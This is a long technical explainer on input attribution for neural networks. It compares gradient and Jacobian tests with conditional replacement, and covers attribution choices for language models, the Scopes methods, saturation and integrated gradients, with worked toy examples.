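# Finding which inputs a neural network's prediction depends on, by local Jacobians and conditional replacement

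## What it means for a prediction to depend on an input

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights, often millions or billions of them. Training sets those weights so that the function turns inputs (sentences, photographs, rows of a table) into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can compute its output for any input, but the computation doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. Input attribution is the attempt to identify those parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

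*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes a classifier that learns to recognise cars from photographs in which a highway often lies behind the car. The classifier could rely on the car's body or on the road, and its accuracy on similar photographs would be high either way. The difference shows only in photographs of cars away from roads, such as a car parked in a field.

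An analyst can test whether a prediction depends on part of the input by differentiating the output with respect to that part, or by replacing the part with something plausible and measuring how much the output changes. Both tests are common, but neither is enough on its own, because "depend" can mean several things, and a method that is sound for one meaning can be badly wrong for another.

### The network as a function

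The input x = (x1, …, xn) has *n* positions. A position is a part of the input that can vary on its own, such as a token (a word or piece of a word), a pixel or patch of an image, a residue (one amino acid in a protein), or a table column. Networks usually give many outputs at once, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The analyst picks one number, say the score for "car", and calls it f(x).

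The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which f changes when xi moves a tiny amount and the other positions stay fixed. If it equals 3, raising xi by 0.001 raises f by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the positions. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so each xi is a vector. The derivatives for one position form a block of the Jacobian, the full matrix of derivatives, and the size of that block measures how sensitive f is to that position.

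The conditional distribution p(xi | x−i), where x−i stands for every position except i, gives the probability of each value of xi among inputs that match the given input everywhere else. In "she poured the tea into her ___", the words "cup" and "mug" have high conditional probability and "theorem" has almost none. Putting "theorem" in the gap gives an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The network still returns a number for it, but one that training never constrained.

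### The three-bit example

Suppose the input is three bits. The first, x1, is a fair coin flip. The second, x2, equals x1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise differs from it. The third, x3, is another fair coin flip, independent of the first two. The model computes f = x1 + x3, and the observed input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 2.

The formula does not contain x2, so changing x2 never changes the output. But someone who knew only x2 could still predict the output fairly well, because the output averages 1.4 when x2 is 1 and 0.6 when x2 is 0. If the columns were ranked by their correlation with the output, x2 would score 0.57, not far below the 0.71 of each of the two columns that the model adds.

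This problem also appears at larger scale. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, simulated data with three columns that a known function used, three highly correlated proxies that it ignored, and twelve columns of noise. Ranking the columns by correlation gave weight to the proxies. A method called knockoffs, which compares each column with a synthetic one that has the same correlations with the other columns, reduced the proxies' weight to zero and separated them more clearly from the columns the function used as the sample grew.

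### Four claims that come apart

A prediction functionally depends on an input position if at least one possible replacement of the value there changes the output while the other positions stay fixed. Whether a replacement changes the output can depend on the values of the other positions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the example "1 OR 1", which equals 1 and stays 1 if either bit alone becomes 0, even though the OR function uses both bits, since "0 OR 1" and "0 OR 0" differ.

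A prediction is locally sensitive to an input position if the prediction's derivative with respect to that position is not zero at the observed input. This describes only infinitesimal changes.

The replacement score measures how much the output changes, on average, when input i is replaced with a plausible value. It is the expected value of (f(x) − f(x′i, x−i))², where x′i is drawn at random from p(xi | x−i), the distribution of input i given the other inputs.

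Finally, a position can be informative about the output, meaning that across the data, knowing its value alone changes the probabilities of the different outputs. An input that the network ignores can be informative only because it correlates with inputs that the network uses, as x2 does.

Only two implications hold among the four. A non-zero derivative implies functional dependence, because some small enough step must change the output. A positive replacement score also implies it, because an average of squared differences is positive only if at least one replacement changed the output. The four small functions below give counterexamples to every other implication. Each row uses the distribution of the three-bit example and the observed input (1, 1, 1), except that in the last row x2 always equals x1.

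| Function | Position | Functional dependence at this input | Derivative | Replacement score | Informative alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x3 | x2 | no | 0 | 0 | yes |
| x1 + x3 − 2·x1·x3 | x1 | yes | −1 | 0.1 | no |
| min(x1, ½) + x3 | x1 | yes | 0 | 0.025 | yes |
| ½·x1 + ½·x2 | x1 | yes | ½ | 0 | yes |

The formula with the product term is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when its two bits differ and 0 when they match. Flipping x1 always flips the answer. But x3 is a fair coin, so the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x1 is, and x1 alone gives no information about it. A search for columns correlated with the answer would therefore discard x1, even though the function depends on it.

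The function with the minimum in it shows saturation. It is flat in x1 above one half, so its derivative at x1 = 1 is zero, even though setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 1.5 to 1. Real classifiers also saturate when they assign a class high probability. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradients for ten images of the digit 0, the five that a small network classified with the highest probability and the five with the lowest. The gradients were close to zero for the high-probability images, but that is not a good reason to conclude that those predictions depended on no pixels.

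The averaging function in the last row adapts another of their examples, in which two columns are exact copies and the function takes half of each. Given one copy, the conditional distribution of the other allows only the value already there, so replacement changes nothing and both columns score zero. The function still uses both columns. For example, it gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), although (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Someone who cares only about the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs can reasonably ignore this, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what happens when the copies disagree.

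This gap disappears under certain conditions. For continuous inputs, Raskutti and colleagues prove that a function ignores a position, over the region where the data lie, exactly when the position adds no information about the output beyond what the other positions carry. The proof assumes that the output is an exact function of the inputs, that this function is reasonably smooth in the position, and that the position still has a continuous spread of values once the others are known. An ordinary network's output meets the first assumption automatically. The third is the most likely to fail, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical.

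The inference from a non-zero derivative to functional dependence can also fail when the inputs are discrete. Suppose the three-bit model has an added term, x2·(1 − x2). The term is zero when x2 is 0 or 1, so the model's output still does not depend on x2 for any binary input, but its derivative with respect to x2 is −1 at x2 = 1. Language models can have the same problem, because the network accepts any vector as an embedding, while real text supplies only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary.

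### The two tests in outline

To run the gradient test, the analyst computes the output once, then uses backpropagation, the procedure that supplies derivatives during training, to get a derivative, or a block of derivatives, for every position. The analyst then ranks the positions by the size of their derivatives. In the three-bit example the gradient is (1, 0, 1), which is correct for all three bits. For language models, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to take the norm (the overall length) of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. The amount of computation and the choice of norm vary with the network.

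The replacement test uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The analyst holds every position but one fixed, draws a substitute for that one from its distribution conditional on the rest, runs the network again, and records the squared change in the output. The score is the average over many draws. In the three-bit example, the substitute for x3 is 0 half the time, which changes the output by 1, so x3 scores 0.5. The score of x2 is 0. Given x2 = 1, the substitute for x1 is 0 only one time in ten, so x1 scores 0.1. The model treats x1 and x3 identically, so the fivefold difference between their scores comes entirely from the data, where x2 nearly determines x1.

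A cruder version deletes a token and compares the probabilities before and after. As "1 OR 1" shows, an unchanged probability means only that this one deletion made no difference with everything else in place. Ferrando and colleagues go too far when they write that the token then has no influence.

### Where the tests came from

Researchers first measured this dependence with derivatives. *NeuralSens* (2020), a paper on software for sensitivity analysis, cites work on neural networks by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek from 1995 and by Muñoz and Czernichow from 1998. In this approach, the analyst computes the derivatives at every training sample to learn which variables matter to the network's predictions in general.

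Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that such an overview gives no reason for any single prediction. They proposed explaining each prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input. In their toy problem, points inside a triangle belong to one class and points outside belong to the other. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on just one coordinate. They also noted that the explanation becomes a vector of zeros wherever the probability is flat.

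Methods that explain a single prediction by replacement date from 2008, when Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published one and Lemaire and colleagues published another. According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, both methods compute the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction as one feature varies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the "1 OR 1" example to criticize this procedure. They proposed varying every subset of the features instead, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of features unless one uses sampling.

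Both ideas were applied to large image networks within weeks of each other. In November 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) measured how a classifier's output changed when parts of an image were covered. In December, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the image saliency map. The map extends an idea from linear models, where the magnitude of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image its class score is approximately linear, with weights equal to the score's derivatives with respect to the input. One backward pass computes all the derivatives, and the map shows the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels for each pixel.

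Simonyan and colleagues then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. Their error was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, which is impressive for a network trained only on image labels and never on locations. But this result measures whether the map finds the object, not whether the network relied on it. If a car classifier relied on the highway, an accurate map would highlight the highway instead of the car and score poorly in the contest.

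The replacement family has since grown large, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that simulate removing a feature. Some replace it with a neutral value, some average over a distribution of substitutes, and others train a separate model for each subset of features.

### The model and the world

Knowing which inputs a network's prediction depends on does not tell us how the data were produced. If a network forecasts rain from a barometer reading, changing the reading changes the forecast, but moving the barometer's needle does not change the weather. A network can also ignore an input that does affect the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Changing X in the world changes Y, but a network that receives both X and M can predict Y perfectly from M alone.

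When inputs are correlated, equally accurate networks can have different gradients, so a gradient describes only the particular network that training produced. *NeuralSens* repeats the contrary claim that once a network predicts with enough precision, its derivatives will be the same whatever its structure or training. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the quantity to predict equals both. One network computes x2 and another computes ½·x1 + ½·x2. Both are right on every example that the data can contain, but their gradients are (0, 1) and (½, ½).

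Conditional replacement draws substitutes that follow the correlations in the data, so its results partly reflect the world as well as the network. Marginal replacement draws the substitute without regard to the rest of the input. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that it therefore routinely evaluates combinations that never arise in practice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider conditional replacement a mistake when the aim is to explain a model's output, while Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that the right choice between the two depends on the application. Neither is enough to support causal conclusions about the world. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions.

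## Computing the Jacobian for each input position

To run the gradient test, an analyst has to choose which output to differentiate and how to reduce each position's derivatives to a single score. Either choice can change how the positions rank, so two analysts who both report "the gradient" of the same model may have computed different quantities.

Computing the Jacobian for the three-bit example involves almost no choices, because the model has one output and each input position is one number. The Jacobian of f = x1 + x3 is the row (1, 0, 1), which is the same at every input because f is linear.

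### Choosing the output to differentiate

A language model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which gives a probability for each possible next token. Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers commonly differentiate the logit or the probability of one token. An analyst can also differentiate the token's log-probability, the difference between two tokens' logits, or a measure of change in the whole distribution.

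A version of the three-bit model with two outputs, A and B, shows why this matters. The logit of A is x1 + x3, and the logit of B is 2·x2. At the input (1, 1, 1), both logits equal 2, so A and B each have probability ½.

| Output | Derivative for x1 | Derivative for x2 | Derivative for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Log-probability of A | ½ | −1 | ½ |

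The first row correctly gives the sensitivity of A's logit to each input, but A's probability also depends on B's logit. Changing x2 has the largest effect on the choice between A and B, even though it doesn't change A's logit. An analyst who wants to know why a model predicted "cup" rather than "mug" should therefore compute the gradient of the difference between those two logits.

The log-probability compares "cup" with every alternative. Its derivative is the derivative of the logit for "cup" minus the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all the logits. With only two outputs, this equals the derivative of the logit difference times 1 − p(A), where p(A) is the probability of A, so the third row is half the second. As p(A) approaches 1, that factor approaches 0, which is one cause of saturation. A single logit's derivative doesn't shrink this way, but it also reflects changes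 that raise all the logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Reducing a block to one number

For an image, the analyst differentiates with respect to each pixel's three colour values. For text, the analyst uses each token's embedding instead, because a token cannot change gradually from "cup" to "mug". In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each output has 3,072 derivatives per token.

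The usual summary of these derivatives is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the norm multiplied by a small distance ε is, to first order, the largest change in the output that any move of length ε in the embedding can cause. The norm discards the sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. It also discards the direction of the move that causes the largest change, and that direction may not lead toward any real token.

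Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The result is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It keeps the sign of the effect but ignores any sensitivity at right angles to the line from the embedding to zero. Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', use the same name for the norm of the list of products, which has no sign. The numbers below, invented for three tokens with two-number embeddings, show how far these summaries can disagree.

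| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Gradient × input | Norm of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| cup | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| her | (4, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −4 | 4 |

The norm of the gradient is largest for "tea" and smallest for "her". The norm of the products gives the reverse order. Gradient × input gives "her" a large negative score and the other two scores of zero.

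Gradient × input also gives zero to any position whose value is zero. At the input (0, 1, 1), the gradient of the three-bit model is still (1, 0, 1), but gradient × input gives (0, 0, 1), even though changing x1 to 1 would raise the output from 1 to 2.

The norm has a different weakness because it depends on units. If a table records height in metres, the derivative with respect to height is a hundred times larger than if it records centimetres, although the model's predictions are the same. A common remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation before differentiating. Similarly, halving every embedding and doubling the weights applied to them would leave the model's behaviour on all text unchanged but double every gradient norm, while gradient × input would stay the same. The ranking within one model would not change, because all the norms would double. Differences in embedding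 length between tokens can affect the ranking, because a move of length 0.1 is a 10% change to an embedding of length 1 but only a 1% change to one of length 10.

A position's gradient norm also depends on its size. If the analyst treats a patch of 256 pixels as one position, and each pixel has the same gradient norm, the patch's norm is 16 times that of a single pixel. Comparisons therefore favour large patches over small ones, and words that the tokenizer splits into four pieces over words that it keeps whole.

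### What the derivatives cost

Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Given a vector v with one weight for each output, it computes the derivatives of the weighted sum of the outputs with respect to every input. This is the vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ. In the two-output example, v = (1, 0) gives the derivatives of A's logit, and v = (1, −1) gives the derivatives of A's logit minus the other logit.

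One backward pass computes the derivatives for all input positions, however long the input. In one example that Liu and colleagues timed on a single graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027. Training is slower because it also needs derivatives with respect to the model's weights, which attribution can skip.

A full block takes much more computation, because each pass gives the derivatives of only one weighted sum of the outputs. Recovering all the derivatives separately takes as many passes as there are outputs. For the final hidden vector of Llama 3.2 3B, from which the model computes its logits, that is 3,072 passes. The vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, but the logits don't require a separate pass for each token. They are a fixed matrix times the hidden vector, so multiplying the hidden vector's Jacobian by that matrix gives the Jacobian of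 the logits.

Often the analyst wants only the size of the block, usually its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hutchinson's estimator approximates this with a few random backward passes. Suppose one position affects two outputs, with derivatives 3 and 4, so the sum of squares is 25. The analyst sets each weight in v to +1 or −1 by a coin flip and runs a backward pass. If the signs match, the result is 7 or −7, and its square is 49. If they differ, the result is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the squared result averages 25, which equals the sum of squares.

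This works because the cross term, 2·3·4, is added half the time and subtracted the other half, so it averages to zero. Cross terms cancel in the same way for any number of outputs. A single draw can be far off, as here, so the analyst averages several before taking the square root. With only a few draws, the square root tends to be slightly too low.

### Three choices of direction

Liu and colleagues build their scores from vector-Jacobian products. They write y for the final hidden vector at the last position, W for the matrix that turns it into logits, and J_t for the derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The score of token t is the norm of vᵀJ_t, where v is a direction in the space of hidden vectors. The choice of v determines which feature of the prediction to explain, and each choice requires one backward pass.

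In Semantic Scope, v is the row of W for a chosen target token, so vᵀy is the target's logit and the score is the ordinary gradient norm. In one example with a small Llama model, the token "Columbia" strongly influenced the logit of "liberal", and "the South" influenced the logit of "conservative".

Temperature Scope sets v to y divided by its length, so vᵀJ_t is the derivative of that length. If y grows longer without changing direction, all the logits grow in proportion and the softmax concentrates more probability on the leading tokens, which lowers the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. If changing an input token affected only the length of y, ranking tokens by their effect on length would therefore also rank them by their effect on entropy. But changing a token usually changes the direction of y too, which can also change the entropy, and Temperature Scope does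 not measure that effect.

Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting sequences of numbers, where many neighbouring values are plausible, so no single token is the right target. When a Llama model continued a simulated chaotic series, the scores were highest in stretches of the series that resembled the values just before the forecast began.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which moving y slightly changes the whole distribution most. Finding that direction requires a measure of change between distributions and that measure's second derivative.

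### Why the whole distribution needs a second derivative

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution q lies from the original distribution p. It equals the sum of pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens i. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a small change to one embedding changes the logits to z′. Since q is the softmax of z′, log qᵢ equals z′ᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Substituting this into the KL divergence and differentiating with respect to z′ᵢ gives qᵢ − pᵢ. At the original input q equals p, so all these derivatives are zero. A score based on the first derivative of the KL divergence would therefore be zero for every token in every text, including the tokens the prediction depends on most.

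Differentiating qᵢ − pᵢ again gives the second derivative, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Since the logits are Wy, the corresponding matrix for changes in y is the Fisher information matrix F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W. A small change δ to the embedding of token t moves y by about J_tδ, so the KL divergence is approximately ½·(J_tδ)ᵀF(J_tδ) = ½·δᵀ(J_tᵀFJ_t)δ.

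Liu and colleagues show that the network's curvature adds no further second-order term, because the chain rule multiplies it by the first derivative of the KL divergence, which is zero at the original input. J_tᵀFJ_t is therefore the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at that input, even though computing it requires only first derivatives of the network.

The two-output example confirms the formula. We can treat its logits as y, which makes W the identity matrix. Both probabilities are ½, so F has ¼ on the diagonal and −¼ elsewhere. Raising x1 changes only the logit of A, at rate 1, so JᵀFJ is ¼. Raising x2 changes only the logit of B, at rate 2, so JᵀFJ is 1. For a step of 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00125 for x1 and 0.005 for x2. Computing the divergence directly from the distributions gives 0.00125 and 0.00499. Doubling the step for x1 quadruples the divergence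 to about 0.005, as expected of a quantity with no first-order term.

A token's embedding can move in thousands of directions. Averaged over moves of equal length in all directions, the KL divergence is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of J_tᵀFJ_t. This sum splits into one term for each eigenvector of F. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of y, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly a move along it changes the distribution. Each term requires its own backward pass. Fisher Scope keeps only the term for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

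For the smallest Llama model, this one direction accounted for only about 37% of the sum of F's eigenvalues on average, and the top ten together accounted for about 65%. A token that changes y strongly in one of the other directions can therefore receive too low a score. Yet when Liu and colleagues raised the number of directions to 256, their test results improved only slightly.

### Testing the scores by removing tokens

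The tests used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and the German-to-English part of IWSLT2017 contains translated talks. Liu and colleagues ranked the tokens in each passage, replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They combined the three drops into one number, which is more negative when the removed tokens mattered more.

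They compared the three Scopes with random removal and with two established gradient methods, integrated gradients and the unsigned form of gradient × input. For each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, they compared the best Scope with the better of the two gradient methods, passage by passage. The table gives the average difference, where negative values mean the Scope did better.

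| Model | LAMBADA | IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.036 | −0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.055 | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.141 | −0.025 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.162 | −0.081 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.109 | −0.037 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.110 | +0.145 |

The Scopes significantly outperformed the older methods in ten of the twelve settings, but mostly by small margins. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, random removal scored −0.26, gradient × input −1.28 and Fisher Scope −1.32, so gradient × input achieved nearly all of the improvement over random removal. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it picks the best of three Scopes and the better of two older methods on the same passages used to test them.

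All ten wins came from Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope, neither of which uses the correct word. This is surprising, because the test measures the probability of that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones the model's likely predictions depend on most.

The result depends partly on what replaces the removed tokens. When the researchers used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all twelve settings. The one significant loss, for Gemma 3 4B on translation, became a win, with Temperature Scope scoring −0.48 against −0.42 for integrated gradients. For Gemma 3 1B, however, the differences among the five gradient-based scores shrank to at most 0.02 on each dataset.

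The results of this test show that a single backward pass finds tokens whose removal does far more damage than removing tokens at random. Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that good performance on the test makes local sensitivity "a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". No token has an embedding of all zeros, so the test measures how the model responds to off-distribution inputs.

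### Influence across a whole document

A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text. To measure how much each token influences those predictions overall, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) define a token's marginal influence in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They sum the Frobenius norms of the Jacobian blocks that link the token's embedding to the logits at each output position, then divide by the total for all tokens.

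For example, suppose a text has three tokens. The blocks for the first token have norms 4, 2 and 1 at the three output positions. The second token can't affect the first output, because the model reads from left to right, and its other two blocks have norms 3 and 1. The third token has a single block, with norm 5. The norms add up to 16, so the marginal influences are 7/16, 4/16 and 5/16. The first token gets the largest share although the third has the largest single block, partly because an early token has more outputs to influence. Before making comparisons, Maiorca and colleagues remove this advantage by subtracting the average for each of 50 zones of the document.

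They then compared marginal influence with attention. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the architecture of most language models, that move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, then adds up vectors computed from those tokens, weighted accordingly. Researchers have long wanted to use these weights to explain predictions, since the model computes them anyway. Maiorca and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the vector the head computes from that token, then combined the results over all heads and output positions.

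In Qwen2.5-0.5B, token rankings by this measure and by marginal influence had an average correlation of 0.635 across 85 documents. Without the adjustment for vector size, the correlation was 0.534. When the researchers compared the attention for one document with the influence for another, the correlation was 0.022.

The link follows from the chain rule if the attention weights stay fixed. In a single attention layer, the Jacobian block from one token to one output is then the sum of the heads' matrices, each multiplied by its attention weight. Larger weights make the block larger unless the heads' contributions cancel, which they mostly didn't in the models Maiorca and colleagues examined. But a correlation of 0.635 leaves about 60% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Some of that may be noise from Hutchinson's estimator, which Maiorca and colleagues used to compute the norms. Even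 so, attention is a rough guide to the Jacobian and shouldn't replace it when there is enough compute for one backward pass.

Different models also tend to agree on which tokens are influential. Estimating every block norm for 16 models would have taken too much compute, so Maiorca and colleagues instead scored tokens by the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. They compared each model's scores with the average ranking of the other models on 100 documents.

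| Score | Agreement with all other models | Agreement with other model families | Agreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the log-probability gradient | 0.772 | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| Gradient × input | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.477 |
| Attention, without vector sizes | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The 0.772 figure is somewhat inflated because most of the 16 models belong to two families. Excluding other models from the same family lowers it to 0.677. The choice of reduction also affects agreement, which is lower in every column with gradient × input.

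The agreement doesn't require attention. Mamba models process text by updating a running state and have no attention heads, yet their marginal influence had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention ranking of 67 other models, close to the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The text and the task of predicting the next token evidently determine much of the pattern.

### When similar predictions imply similar Jacobians

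Two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to a model's output changes that output by at most 0.01 but changes the derivative with respect to x1 by up to 10. The theorem Maiorca and colleagues prove about marginal influence therefore needs a smoothness assumption, which is that moving one embedding by a short distance r changes a Jacobian block by at most M·r, where M is a constant. The theorem also assumes that each prediction depends to some minimum degree on the latest token, and that dependence on earlier tokens fades with distance.

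Suppose two such models' logits differ by at most δ, even after any one embedding moves a short way in any direction. Over a step of length r, the changes in their logits can then differ by at most 2δ, so their average slopes differ by at most 2δ/r. Because the slopes may vary along the step, the slopes at the starting point can differ by a further M·r. Choosing r to minimize the sum of these two terms gives a bound of 2√(2Mδ), which is about 0.28 when M is 1 and δ is 0.01. As δ shrinks, the two models' derivatives must converge, and so must their marginal influences.

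The condition on the logits is strict because it also covers embeddings that no real text produces. The two networks from the previous section that compute x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 don't meet it, because their outputs differ when only one column changes.

Maiorca and colleagues tested smoothness by moving embeddings in random directions, and the blocks mostly changed in proportion to the step. They acknowledge that such samples can't establish a limit that holds everywhere, so the theorem may explain why real models agree but doesn't prove that they must. The results are consistent with the theorem. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, those with more similar logits also had more similar influence scores, with a correlation of −0.88 between the gap in logits and the agreement in scores.

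### The detached Jacobian

Multiplying the three-bit model's Jacobian, (1, 0, 1), by the input, (1, 1, 1), gives 2, which equals the output. This equality holds because the function is linear and has no constant term, and it fails for a transformer. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes a modified derivative that restores it. The modified derivative gives a matrix for each token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's final hidden vector.

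Golden treats the variance that normalisation layers divide by, the nonlinear part of each activation function, and the attention weights as constants during differentiation. This affects only the backward pass, so the model's output doesn't change. The result is called the "detached Jacobian", after the software command that excludes a value from differentiation.

The true and detached derivatives can have opposite signs, as they do at x = −2 for Swish, a common activation function that multiplies x by sigmoid(x). The sigmoid there is 0.119, so the output is −0.238. Freezing the sigmoid gives a detached derivative of 0.119, and multiplying this by −2 recovers the output. The true derivative is −0.091. Raising x to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.247, as the true derivative predicts, whereas the detached derivative predicts a rise. The true derivative measures how the output responds to a small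 change in the input, while the detached one measures how the output adds up from the input once certain values are fixed.

On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian reproduced the output of several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce it. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input it was computed for, and argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs never fall between token embeddings. But testing whether a prediction depends on a token means asking what would happen with a different token in its place, and the detached Jacobian's accuracy doesn't extend to that new input.

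Exact reconstruction also doesn't establish which inputs the output depends on. Take the function x1·x2 at (2, 3), where the output is 6. Freezing x1 gives the coefficients (0, 2), which attribute the whole output to x2, while freezing x2 gives (3, 0), which attribute it all to x1. Both reproduce 6, but the true gradient, (3, 2), shows that the output responds to both inputs. Attention similarly multiplies weights by vectors, and Golden freezes the weights. The detached Jacobian therefore omits any effect a token has on the prediction by changing the attention weights, although the true Jacobian includes it.

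## Inputs that the gradient misses

A derivative of zero doesn't show that a network ignores an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient test gives x a score of zero, even though moving x to 0 lowers the output by 1.

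### Saturation

A flat region like this can arise inside the network or in the final step that turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first class's logit minus the second's. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the derivative of p with respect to each input contains this factor, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

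Suppose one position adds 4.6 to z, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.99. Removing that contribution lowers p by 0.49, but the gradient predicts a fall of 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.05.

This factor is the same for every position, so it doesn't change the ranking within one input. But it misleads an analyst who compares scores across inputs or treats every score below a threshold as zero. Saturation inside the network can be worse, because it can change the ranking by flattening the function in one position and not in another, as in min(x1, ½) + x3 from the first section.

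Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes the factor p(1 − p), but not the saturation inside the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation both at the output and inside GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to full. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness, even when the final probability was well below 1. The logit and the activity of the intermediate layers levelled off too.

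A flat curve doesn't prove that each pixel's derivative is near zero, because positive and negative effects can cancel. But for a photograph of a camera, the absolute size of the derivatives was also nearly zero at full brightness, and much larger in dark versions of the image. The largest derivatives were on the camera in the dark versions, but mostly to its left and above it at full brightness.

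Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that training produces this pattern because, once the network has learned a feature well, typical inputs lie far from the decision boundary, where the function is flat. If this hypothesis is right, the gradient is most likely to miss the features that the network has learned best. Saturation can occur in recurrent language networks such as LSTMs as well as in image networks.

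### Replacing one token with another

Text adds another problem because a derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a token can only jump from one embedding to another. An analyst can estimate the effect of a jump by multiplying each derivative by the change in the corresponding embedding coordinate and adding up the products. One backward pass gives the derivatives needed to do this for every word in the vocabulary, but the estimate assumes that they stay constant between the current embedding and the new one.

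Suppose an embedding is a single number e and the output is tanh(3e), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The current token has e = 1 and the alternative has e = −1, so replacing the token changes e by −2. The derivative at e = 1 is 0.0296, so the gradient predicts an output change of about −0.06. The actual change is −1.99, more than thirty times as large.

A derivative can also be zero without any flat region. The function 1 − e² has zero derivative at its peak, e = 0, but any step away lowers the output, and a step to e = 1 lowers it by 1.

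### Integrated gradients

The standard remedy is to use derivatives from more than one place. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline b, such as a black image, and follow the straight line from b to the input x. They average each derivative along the line and multiply it by the distance that the position travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

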